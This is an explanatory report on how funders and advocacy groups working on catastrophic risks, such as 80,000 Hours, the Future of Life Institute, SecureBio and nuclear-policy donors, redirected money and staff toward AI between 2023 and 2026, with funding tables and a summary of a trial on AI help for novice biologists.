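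*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains why 80,000 Hours changed its focus. Staff thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought that people who joined the field soon could do more than those who joined later, because it was still possible to influence AI laws and norms. Covering AI safety well was their first priority, but they had too few writers and researchers to do it.

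AI had been at the top of the charity's list of pressing problems since 2016. Many staff already treated it as the priority, and the advisers had been favouring people interested in it, though the podcast still covered a broader range of topics. The announcement made this long-standing preference official, but it also meant the charity would stop producing new material for readers who didn't share it.

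How much each programme changed depended on how much its broader work took away from its work on AI. Listing a biosecurity job takes very little away from the search for AI jobs, so the job board kept listing jobs in other fields but set a higher bar for them. An article about nuclear policy takes weeks that the same person could spend writing about AI, so the charity would mostly stop publishing new articles on subjects irrelevant to AGI. It would also do little or no research on careers in other fields, and less to build the effective altruism community. It kept its old articles and podcasts online, though it might promote them less, and went ahead with a book version of its general career guide.

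The new test for a piece of work was "How much does this work help make AI go better?", which is broader than asking whether the work is about AI. Biosecurity work qualifies where AI makes an attack easier. Staff gave their recent update to material on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, as an example of a borderline case. Much of biosecurity could therefore stay within the new strategy, while planning for volcanic winter would be harder to justify.

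80,000 Hours said it would need strong reasons to change course again. It said it might reconsider if it learned something new about where AI was heading or how well the new strategy was working, and it planned to identify warning signs in advance. The announcement didn't specify any, such as AI failing to reach a certain ability by a given date, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the strategy is failing.

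Until January 2026 the page referred to AGI by 2030. It now refers to AGI "within the next decade", and staff explain in a note that they think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though they give neither period a probability above one half. The strategy stayed the same when the estimate moved later. That is consistent, since a technology that may arrive in 2033 still leaves little time to write laws, but it shows that the decision depended less on the original date than the first announcement implied.

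A reader named Rocky objected in detail in the comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement. Rocky found the new direction valuable but wanted it to have its own name and organisation, and wanted at least a small version of the old service to continue. Thirteen years of work had given the charity a reputation and a place in search results that a newcomer couldn't quickly match. Rocky also argued from the charity's own premises that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs its nuclear and biosecurity experts at their best during those years, including the ones who don't believe the forecast.

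A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. The immediate question, they said, was what to do with the people and website it already had, and the website didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was. They accepted that the charity might lose part of its traditional audience, which could reduce its effect on AI, but weighed this against other audiences it might gain. The two sides mostly agreed that work on nuclear and biological risks was important, but disagreed about whether 80,000 Hours should be the organisation to keep introducing people to it.

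Groups outside AI will probably feel the effect on recruitment slowly. A think tank that hires a junior nuclear analyst in 2028 needs someone who became interested in nuclear policy some years earlier. Old articles can still draw some people to the field, and the job board can still show the vacancy to trained applicants, but there is much less new material to lead an undecided student toward the subject. The charity acknowledged that other fields would become more neglected, and suggested that someone else start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

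The audience of 80,000 Hours has grown, which makes it harder to tell whether people now spend less time on its content about other risks. In a review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that its staff grew by 53 percent between 2022 and 2024 and that total time spent with its content rose by 30 percent, from about 446,000 hours to 579,000. The total for the first part of 2025 was more than double that for all of 2024, mainly because of a new video programme. If total time doubles, the time spent on other risks falls only if their share drops by more than half. Viewing hours are also a poor guide to job changes, since a ten-minute conversation with an adviser can matter more than a year of videos.

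80,000 Hours had also restarted its headhunting and planned to expand it for AI roles. This may affect advocacy groups sooner than its articles do, because a headhunter can approach an experienced biosecurity analyst who wasn't looking for a new job. The charity also encouraged other organisations to ask whether their plans matched their own best guess about AI timelines, and to consider work that would produce results sooner. A group that expects to spend ten years getting a new hazard onto a national risk register would find that advice uncomfortable, whatever its view of AI.

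Other organisations split or renamed themselves. Rethink Priorities had come close to what Rocky wanted when it started a separate AI policy think tank. The Legal Priorities Project, which studied how law could protect future generations, turned the whole organisation toward AI and became the Institute for Law & AI. A new name reliably shows what work a group wants funders and officials to bring to it, but it is weaker evidence of what its staff were doing in the months before and after the change.

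### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute had less financial reason than almost any other group to follow the funders, and its finances leave it free to work on other risks, such as asteroids. According to the institute's *Finances*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it an unconditional gift in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. The institute did little fundraising in 2025 and covered its shortfall from its own funds. It also refuses money from governments and from companies trying to build AGI.

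The Future of Life Institute has chosen to focus on AI. Its *Our work* page lists 33 projects, most of which are campaigns, contests, grants and policy work on AI. The joint letter with the Elders is about the only one that treats climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons as problems in their own right. *Policy and Research* gives the policy team's aim as better governance of AI and of its "intersection with biological, nuclear and cyberrisk". The website's menu still has headings for biotechnology and nuclear weapons, but the main text on the home page is about AI.

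This was a change of degree, because the institute already worked on AI before 2023. It ran what it calls the first grant programme for AI safety, from 2015 to 2017, and wrote an early set of AI principles in 2017. In early 2023 its description of itself still began with catastrophic risks in general. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026), announcing a joint project, described the institute as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, with more than 35 full-time staff.

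The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) also describes a year spent mostly on AI. The institute worked on the EU's AI Act, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, a campaign against deepfakes, an index that graded AI companies on safety, and a treaty on autonomous weapons. Even its research programme on poverty, health, energy and climate was about how AI would affect them. The main exception was the Elders letter, which had nearly 4,000 signatories by the institute's latest count.

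The Future of Life Institute's spending matters to other groups because most of it goes to grants, which made up $26.7 million of the $46.2 million it spent in 2025. Its accounts don't divide the money by risk, but its *2025 Grants* page describes eight of the institutional grants, and seven are clearly about AI. They include support for a documentary-style investigation of the AI industry, a faith-based AI project in Utah and a fellowship for people starting careers in European AI policy. The eighth supports optimistic visions of the future. The eight are only a selection, since many other grants that year went through open calls. Still, a small catastrophic-risk group reading the page would see little reason to apply for funding for a project on food reserves.

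### Government demand after Bletchley

The EU's AI Act gave groups like these another reason to work on AI. After the Act came into force in August 2024, the European Commission needed a code of practice explaining how companies that make general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under it. ORCG joined several of the working groups that helped draft the code, and reported that Longview's funding supported this work. ORCG said it had also been in touch with AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI.

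Government demand can reach a small group through its funders. A drafting process has meetings, deadlines and a text that somebody will adopt, so a funder can see what a year of staff time would buy. ORCG could take part because a funder paid for its time. A larger group, such as the Future of Life Institute, can respond without waiting for a grant. The institute published recommendations before the Seoul summit of May 2024, the successor to the Bletchley summit. It also built an online guide to the AI Act, runs a newsletter about it, and belongs to the American AI Safety Institute's consortium.

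It is uncertain how much of this was driven by government demand. Membership of a consortium or a working group shows that a government was open to outside participants, but it may not have sought out that particular group. The Future of Life Institute describes itself as an adviser to governments around the world, but any advocacy group has reason to say this. Firmer evidence would be commissioned reports, invitations to testify or clauses in a law that match a group's draft. ORCG's retrospective on the AI Act is evidence of this type, but a group is not the best judge of its own influence.

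There is even less evidence on hiring. Catastrophic-risk groups were one obvious place for the new government institutes to recruit, but there is no good count of how many people made that move, or how many had previously worked on pandemics or nuclear weapons. Funding for training programmes suggests that funders expected the jobs to exist. The Talos Fellowship, which received a 2025 grant from the Future of Life Institute, employs and supports people who want to start careers in European AI policy. This is some evidence about the supply of candidates, but it does not show who the governments hired.

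ORCG's experience also shows that demand from officials does not fully explain the move toward AI. In its emergency call for $55,000, ORCG said it was already working with four countries' OECD delegations and saw an opening in Brazil. It also said its proposed hospital study had the backing of the organisation that manages laboratories and clinics for Mexico's public health insurer in the north-east of the country. ORCG was describing its own prospects to raise money, so it was probably somewhat optimistic. Even so, officials were willing to discuss other catastrophes in 2025. ORCG had a government process to join and a funder who would pay for its time on AI, but for the other risks it mostly had only the officials' interest.

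### Studying other risks through AI

At the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), by contrast, nuclear and biological specialists kept their subjects and added AI. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded FAS in 1945, and its Global Risk Program covers nuclear war, pandemics, biological attack and asteroid collisions. *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) announced an 18-month project, paid for by the Future of Life Institute, on how AI affects nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. The grant was 27 times what ORCG needed to continue its non-AI work, though FAS is a much larger organisation.

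The project held six roundtables. Four dealt with AI in a particular field: nuclear command and stability, biology, cybersecurity and military decisions. The fifth was about AGI and systems that might escape human control, and the last tried to connect the others. More than 300 people attended the workshops, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gave six briefings to policymakers and government offices. FAS's *AI & Global Risk Gala* lists six shorter papers published between June 2025 and March 2026, including two about nuclear weapons and one about biology. The main report came out in May 2026, with a gala in Washington.

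The named participants included the co-director of the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two members of Longview's nuclear staff. All four gave some of their time to AI without changing jobs.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), the argument for treating these fields together rests on a formula that security analysts have long used:

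Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the people or systems that might cause harm and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that would let them succeed, such as an overworked laboratory inspector or an untested military program. Consequence is the damage that follows. FAS argued that AI could raise all three by helping an attacker design a pathogen, adding complexity that hides faults in important systems, and leaving officials less time to respond.

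Because the formula multiplies its three terms, a 20 percent rise in each due to AI would raise risk by about 73 percent (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728). Nobody can measure the terms that precisely, and FAS used the formula mainly to find places where governments could intervene. A government that halves the consequences of an attack also halves the risk, even if it can do nothing about who attacks or how capable their tools are. This is the main reason to build resilience, and it applied equally before ChatGPT.

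The case for this kind of work depends on how one sees AI. FAS described three views: that AI is largely overhyped; that it is a powerful but manageable technology, like electricity; and that it may lead to autonomous systems beyond human control. FAS worked mostly from the second and third views. People who hold the first view worry, among other things, that AI distracts policymakers, and they could make the same objection to a project that has nuclear experts spend time on AI.

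Most of the FAS recommendations would make no sense if AI had never been invented, which suggests that they are new work rather than old work under a new label. They include testing AI models, securing and controlling access to them, deciding how the armed forces and laboratories may use them, and getting defensive tools to the right people before attackers have the same abilities. These are AI governance measures, informed by what nuclear and biological specialists know about accidents and attacks. The last group of recommendations, on resilience, combines measures specific to AI, such as a way to shut down a runaway system, with better public health plans and crisis communication, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

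The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) doesn't seem to have closed anything to make room for the project. Its long-running Nuclear Information Project continued, and that project's staff helped with the AI report. The clearest change was in how people thought. One staff member, who had started out in nuclear nonproliferation, wrote for FAS that they joined the AI project focused on nuclear weapons and left it more interested in how AI multiplies several risks at once. This is one person's account, published by the organisation that ran the project, but a researcher who comes to see the field this way will probably propose different work next time, even without an earmarked grant.

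This approach favours the risks that AI affects most directly. None of the six roundtables was about feeding people after a nuclear war or about asteroids, although asteroids are on the Global Risk Program's list. ORCG had tried a similar argument in its emergency call, where it said that AI might raise tensions between countries, weaken nuclear deterrence and speed up the design of biological weapons. That argument gives a funder more reason to worry about nuclear war, but it doesn't make a food plan for Brazil look more like AI work, because the plan would be the same whatever started the war.

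## What happened to biosecurity work

Biosecurity work aims to prevent dangerous outbreaks and limit their harm, whether they start naturally, through a laboratory accident or in an attack. After 2023 it fared better than work on other risks outside AI. It kept a large funder and its own specialist organisations, and AI gave officials a new reason to care about it. If an AI model can help someone make a pathogen, both AI safety and pandemic specialists have to deal with it. Because of this overlap, the Future of Life Institute paid the Federation of American Scientists for work on bioengineering, and other general advocates have taken up biosecurity for the same reason.

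### Coefficient Giving's budget

Coefficient Giving is the large funder of biosecurity work. Its biosecurity *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May 2026, put its grants in the field to date at hundreds of millions of dollars. The yearly amounts below come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The AI column covers technical safety, security and efforts to bring people into the AI field.

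| Year | AI | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | $30m | 15% |
| 2025 | $351m | $65m | 16% |
| 2026 | over $1,000m (full-year forecast) | over $150m (part of the year) | about 13% |

Coefficient's biosecurity budget has grown about fivefold since 2024, but biosecurity's share has hardly changed. The 2026 share will probably end up a little higher, because it is calculated from only part of a year's biosecurity grants but a full year's forecast for AI. AI funding grew far more in dollars. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI, about as much as in all of 2025. Biosecurity's share at Coefficient was still roughly twice its share at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave biosecurity about 7 percent of its 2025 round.

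The growth looks less impressive compared with 2022, before Coefficient's series begins. By the middle of that year, the FTX Future Fund had put roughly $30 million into biological risk and recovery from catastrophe, as much as Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme committed in all of 2024. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a 2023 donor guide, noted that the collapse of FTX and the withdrawal of other funders had taken millions of dollars out of the field. Some of the growth since 2024 has therefore replaced money the field had lost.

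The two columns are also hard to separate. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Emily Oehlsen, its president, took over biosecurity in mid-2024 and AI in early 2025. In 2024 the technical AI safety team spent about $25 million on tests of what AI agents can do. Governments and AI companies were already using some of these tests to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or creating a pandemic. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant, which Open Philanthropy counted as AI work, to measure how well a group of human experts did on a virology test.

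Open Philanthropy classified some general catastrophic-risk advocacy as AI work. Its grant list, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, includes $2.32 million to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, with advanced AI as the focus area. Open Philanthropy assigned the same focus area to a $580,236 grant to Good Ancestors Policy for the same purpose. Such groups also work on pandemics, so some pandemic advocacy now depends on an AI budget.

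Specialist biosecurity groups still had dedicated funding. The same list contains 24 grants under biosecurity, mostly from about 2023 to 2025, totaling $32.1 million. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on outbreak detection and on AI, received $8 million in three grants. The Council on Strategic Risks received $6.53 million for fellowships, policy work and running costs, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense received $4.6 million. Another $5.1 million went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which has a biosecurity unit. Most of these groups could win large grants without making AI their main subject.

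### The four pillars

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient's biosecurity programme, set out its plan for defending against engineered pandemics in *The Four Pillars*. He argued that vaccines for known threats will not be enough, because nobody can list every pathogen an attacker might build. The plan's four priorities make use of the fact that every pathogen has to enter a body to harm it, and that one has to spread widely to cause a catastrophe, which makes it possible to detect.

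| Priority | How it works | Target for the end of 2027 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Reusable respirators protect the people who keep power, water and hospitals running | 30 million respirators stockpiled in the United States | Under $500m |
| Hardening buildings | Air filters, ultraviolet light and disinfectant vapours give people safe places to live and work | Ordinary people can convert a building within two weeks | $5–10m a year |
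| Pathogen-agnostic detection | Sequencing the genetic material in samples can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for | Recognition at least a month before most people would have caught it | Under $100m a year |
| Rapid countermeasures | Scientists develop drugs and vaccines once they have identified the threat | None given | None given |

The first three are meant to allow time for the fourth. A good respirator lets through about one particle in a hundred. If two people each wear one that also filters exhaled air, a particle has to pass through both, which cuts exposure by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. Infections that double every three days grow about a thousandfold in a month, so the detection system has to detect the pathogen when about one person in a thousand has caught it.

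Buying 30 million respirators for $500 million would require the price to fall. That budget allows less than $17 each, and Snyder-Beattie gave a typical price of $20 to $80. He thought a dedicated effort could lower the price a lot, and noted that some overseas manufacturers said they could already make them for under $5.

None of the four priorities depends on AI. A respirator works equally well against a natural influenza virus and one designed with a chatbot. AI matters more to the timetable. When 80,000 Hours asked in 2025 whether AI explained the two-and-a-half-year deadline, Snyder-Beattie answered "Possibly". He had chosen the deadline partly because he thought it was achievable, but he also thought even a 10 percent chance of AI speeding up weapons development was reason to hurry.

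Mirror bacteria gave Snyder-Beattie a reason for urgency separate from AI. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise these bacteria, which could then persist in soil and dust. More than 30 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned about them in *Science* in 2024, with help from an Open Philanthropy grantee. He estimated the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10 percent but no more than 80 percent.

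The four pillars do not closely match how the money was spent. In the same interview, Snyder-Beattie said most of the budget went to prevention, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and guardrails on AI models. The 2026 call for proposals listed protective equipment, air filters and disinfectant vapours among its main interests, together with AI safeguards, policy work and recruitment. But it placed detection, rapid countermeasures and ultraviolet light outside the core priorities, where Coefficient Giving was "much less likely to fund proposals".

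Coefficient Giving still listed all four pillars of its plan in its chief executive's letter in March 2026, and it was already funding SecureBio's detection project. Snyder-Beattie had also told 80,000 Hours that his team made very few grants by waiting for applications. It usually looked for the right people and asked them to do the work. But an independent group with a new idea for rapid diagnostics had less chance of funding in the 2026 call than one with a new way to test AI models.

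### How biosecurity staff became AI evaluators

Once chatbots could answer practical laboratory questions, AI companies needed to know how good the answers were. A software engineer can't judge whether a model has correctly diagnosed a failed experiment, so the companies needed people who had worked in laboratories. Biosecurity groups had such people, who also knew which kinds of knowledge could do harm.

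SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known product of this demand. Its questions cover laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments, which scientists mostly learn by experience. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the AI model Beam, describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting images.

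Companies soon began using the test to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at the documents companies publish with new models. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations for biological risk, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio's test was one of the three most common sets.

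*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how this changed SecureBio, whose AI team tripled in size in 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI cited the team's tests in their safety documents, and the team began licensing the tests to several leading companies. It then moved from measuring models to changing them, drawing up lists of dangerous biological topics so that companies could remove such material from training data. Several companies used this work in designing their models.

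The virus specialists who had written the tests were well placed to say how governments should respond to the results, and they began advising on AI rules without leaving biosecurity. SecureBio's staff gave a national security briefing, presented to a committee that advises the US government on export controls, and briefed CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They also won a research contract from CAISI and took part in another for the EU's AI Office.

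SecureBio has a conflict of interest because it earns money from companies whose models it assesses. A multi-year grant from Coefficient makes it less dependent on that income, and publishing results helps outsiders check its work. SecureBio now has a public dashboard with scores from nine companies' models over more than three years. It shows that the leading models have outscored human experts on these tests and are still improving.

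On SecureBio's separate test on human pathogens, a score of 31 percent is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own specialities. Beam scored 61 percent, the highest of the 13 models compared. However, a model that outscores experts on written questions may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience, and Mueller and Donoughe described the link between test scores and real-world risk as an open question.

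### What happened when beginners used AI in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 people could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

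Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) succeeded, which was not a significant difference. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session.

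The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success modestly less likely or much more likely.

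Because so few participants succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, nearly three times the actual figure. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

Participants also had trouble getting good help from the models, which often gave wrong answers on the hardest design task. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

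The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or about the stronger models of late 2026. The models ran without their safety filters, so they could give help that they might refuse to ordinary users. The researchers also supplied a working laboratory and materials, so success would not have shown that someone could do the whole job alone.

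The result increased demand for evaluators. Hong and colleagues concluded that policy needs repeated tests in real laboratories, because written tests may overstate what beginners can do. Coefficient requested proposals for similar studies of whether AI can help experts with new and dangerous pathogens. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, had helped pay for the first trial. Such a trial employs laboratory scientists for months, and a stronger model can make the result outdated soon after they finish.

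### What biosecurity gained and what it may have lost

The clearest gain for biosecurity work was access to policymakers. In 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation and a former White House official, told Founders Pledge that policymakers were "sick and tired of hearing about the pandemic". Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that COVID fatigue had left government with little interest in anything bigger. In 2025 a U.S. House committee held a hearing on biosecurity and AI, where speakers repeatedly cited SecureBio's test. That July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for investment in biosecurity.

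Access did not guarantee funding. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, praised the plan but urged lawmakers to fund CAISI and its parent agency, because the administration had also proposed cuts. Officials who became interested in pandemics through AI may also prefer to fund tests of AI models rather than hospital capacity or disease surveillance.

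Many biosecurity advocates would accept less work on natural outbreaks in exchange for more on deliberate attacks. *Why We're Launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* argues that the worst biological risks come mostly from engineering, because natural diseases evolve to survive and spread and have no particular tendency to kill everyone. AI may be adding to those risks. On this view, a charity that leaves natural outbreaks to governments and works on deliberate attacks is spending its money where it matters most.

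Government budgets support part of that argument. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts American spending on biodefence at $27 billion in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2019, so Coefficient's $150 million would add little more than half a percent. Snyder-Beattie estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked full-time on plans that covered the worst cases. He had chosen biosecurity over AI for much the same reason. He put the risk of extinction from biology at 1 to 3 percent and used 30 percent as an example for AI, which would make AI 10 to 30 times as dangerous. On those numbers, biosecurity is the better choice only if its neglect and the availability of workable solutions outweigh the difference in risk.

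The case for working on natural pandemics rests on how likely they are. Snyder-Beattie himself cited a Center for Global Development estimate of about a 50 percent chance of another pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. Such a pandemic would probably not threaten human survival, but it could kill millions of people. Safeguards on AI models would not fix a problem noted in SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*: the world still had no reliable way to trigger a strong response to an infectious disease.

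Some of the work serves both purposes. Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection* invited proposals for early-warning systems that would work for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks alike. Other donors also still pay for ordinary outbreak surveillance. Coefficient Giving reported in a newsletter that Sentinel, a surveillance project with no connection to AI safety, had won $100 million from the MacArthur Foundation, more than Coefficient's whole biosecurity budget for 2025. (It is separate from the funder Sentinel Bio.)

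Funding for health capacity and for drugs against natural diseases looks more at risk. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants included $1 million for an influenza drug and $427,900 for antivirals against henipaviruses, which spread from bats to people. In 2026 such projects would have had to compete for funding without being core priorities, and none of the main categories covered hospitals or general public health systems. AI may not be the main reason, since Snyder-Beattie's team had always concentrated on worst cases, and a hospital system that copes well with a bad influenza season might still fail against an engineered pathogen.

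Treaty work received very little money. The only grant on Open Philanthropy's list that names the Biological Weapons Convention was $43,484 for a retreat in 2024, about 0.1 percent of the total. Some of the larger policy grants may also have supported work on the treaty, and the public record is incomplete. But ORCG could not count on money for its planned paper on the convention, even as SecureBio was winning government contracts to test AI models. Rival states must agree before the convention can have inspectors, and a charity can't easily bring about that agreement by the end of 2027. A company with a new model to release will pay for a virology test and can use it within weeks.

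## What happened to nuclear work

The independent nuclear experts who propose treaties, criticise war plans or host unofficial talks between rivals depend heavily on foundations. Governments own the weapons and keep much about them secret, and nuclear policy groups have no customers like the AI companies that pay for virology tests. The MacArthur Foundation, by most counts the largest of these funders, decided to leave the field in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The later turn to AI helps explain why newer catastrophic-risk donors did so little to replace its money.

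### MacArthur's exit

Foundations had been leaving nuclear work for decades. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation withdrew in the 2000s. Many nuclear groups turned to government grants, but those shrank too.

The MacArthur Foundation stayed in nuclear work much longer. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its giving at $460 million over three decades, followed by $100 million between 2015 and 2020 for a plan centred on ending the production of material usable in weapons. The foundation then spent a final $30 million between 2021 and 2023.

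An outside evaluation in 2020 found that MacArthur's grantees had done a good deal to reduce nuclear risk, partly by giving governments credible proposals and keeping channels of communication open. But it found no clear route to the foundation's own goals, which included a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The Arms Control Association, in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, asked why the board hadn't simply changed the goals. The association had a financial interest in the matter, since MacArthur provided a quarter of its $1.6 million budget.

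Two commenters on Benjamin Todd's post *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* disagreed about the real reason for MacArthur's exit, but none of their explanations involved AI. One recalled a minority view among experts that MacArthur had spent a lot for too little effect. The other replied that the evaluation had judged only the plan for weapons material, and thought internal politics and shifting priorities had driven the decision.

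Estimates of how much funding the field stood to lose vary. When Longview Philanthropy announced a nuclear programme in 2022, it quoted two estimates that MacArthur provided around half of all nuclear philanthropy. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used averages over several years and put the share at about a third.

| Estimate | Whole field, per year | MacArthur's part |
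|---|---|---|
| Peace and Security Funding Index, 2018 | $51.9m | 54% (about $28m) |
| ORS Impact, MacArthur's evaluator | $81m | 45% (about $36m) |
| Toma, average for 2014–2020 | $47m | 32% (about $15m) |

MacArthur's $100 million over six years averages about $17 million a year, close to Toma's figure. The higher estimates may reflect years with unusually large grants.

Total funding may already have been falling before the announcement. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, gives $83.7 million for 2018, $33.5 million for 2020 and $27.2 million for 2021. Funding on these figures fell 60 percent between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur said it was leaving. The true fall was probably less steep, because foundations often record multi-year grants in the year they approve them, and the newest figures in such databases are often incomplete.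 The question's 2018 figure is also far above the one in the table, although both come from the same funders' index.

### Why newer donors did not fill the gap

Longview, which advises wealthy donors, started its nuclear programme because MacArthur was leaving. It recruited Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the other main foundation in the field. Matthew Gentzel, who had worked on AI policy, joined him. The programme's first grant gave $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, mainly to make conflicts less likely to turn nuclear by influencing decisions about buying and deploying weapons. Longview had no fixed budget but expected it could fund about $10 million of projects if the team found enough good ones.

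Toma treated this as $10 million a year. On that assumption, the field would lose MacArthur's $15 million and gain Longview's $10 million, so its funding would fall only from $47 million to $42 million.

According to Todd, the $10 million a year was to come from the FTX Future Fund, but it never arrived because FTX collapsed. Without it, Toma's sum comes to $32 million. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, in early 2024, Todd gave a similar estimate of perhaps $30 million for the whole field and wrote that the effective altruism community was giving nuclear security almost nothing. Longview's two specialists had about $500,000 to allocate in 2023, a twentieth of the planned $10 million a year.

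The first setback for the replacement money was a bankruptcy, but the turn to AI affected what happened next. Open Philanthropy could have stepped in, but Todd explained that it had raised its funding bar and chosen to focus on AI safety and biosecurity. It did recommend $500,000 over two years for Robichaud's grantmaking, which is $250,000 a year, or one fortieth of what the Future Fund had planned.

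A shortage of staff time can't fully explain why Open Philanthropy gave so little, because Longview already employed two people who knew the field but had almost nothing to spend. Todd thought $3 million a year would let them fund the best projects MacArthur had dropped. Open Philanthropy would still have had to check their work, but it wouldn't have needed a nuclear team of its own.

A lack of money explains Open Philanthropy's absence from nuclear policy less well now than it did in 2023. By 2025 it was directing over $1 billion a year, and $10 million for nuclear policy would have been about 1 percent of that. Its continued absence looks like a judgment about priorities. For example, it gave $6.53 million under biosecurity to the Council on Strategic Risks, which works on both nuclear and biological threats. That was four times Longview's first nuclear grant.

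Part of that judgment predates ChatGPT. In the forum discussion *Nuclear safety security why doesn't EA prioritize it more*, one participant argued that a nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone, while an engineered pandemic might, so donors who care most about the distant future will favour biosecurity. Another participant doubted that many biological risks could cause extinction either. People who accept the first argument would have ranked nuclear war below AI in 2021 as well. The growth of AI safety then gave them many more projects to fund ahead of nuclear work.

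Todd wasn't sure that nuclear policy was a better use of money than AI safety or biosecurity, and didn't think Open Philanthropy was obviously wrong. He hoped someone else would fund the work, perhaps a donor who was sceptical about AI risk. The sums were large for the field but small compared with spending on the weapons themselves. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026) reported an estimate that the world spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, about 4,000 times the philanthropic total for early 2024.

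### The consortium

In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation formed the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). The members pledged up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie. The Global Challenges Foundation joined in early 2026.

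Members read the same applications but each decides what to fund, and they can match one another's grants. Persbo and Seyle, both of PAX sapiens, hoped this would attract donors by letting them compare projects and share what they learned. Robichaud suggested in Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) that people might look back on this as the time when the field revived.

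The pledge averages $5.1 million a year, about half of what the Future Fund had planned and a third of what MacArthur used to give. Some of it may not have been extra money, since Carnegie, Longview and Founders Pledge were already funding nuclear work.

The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications for its first round of grants. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) listed 12 winners, a success rate of about 2.4 percent. They shared $5.44 million.

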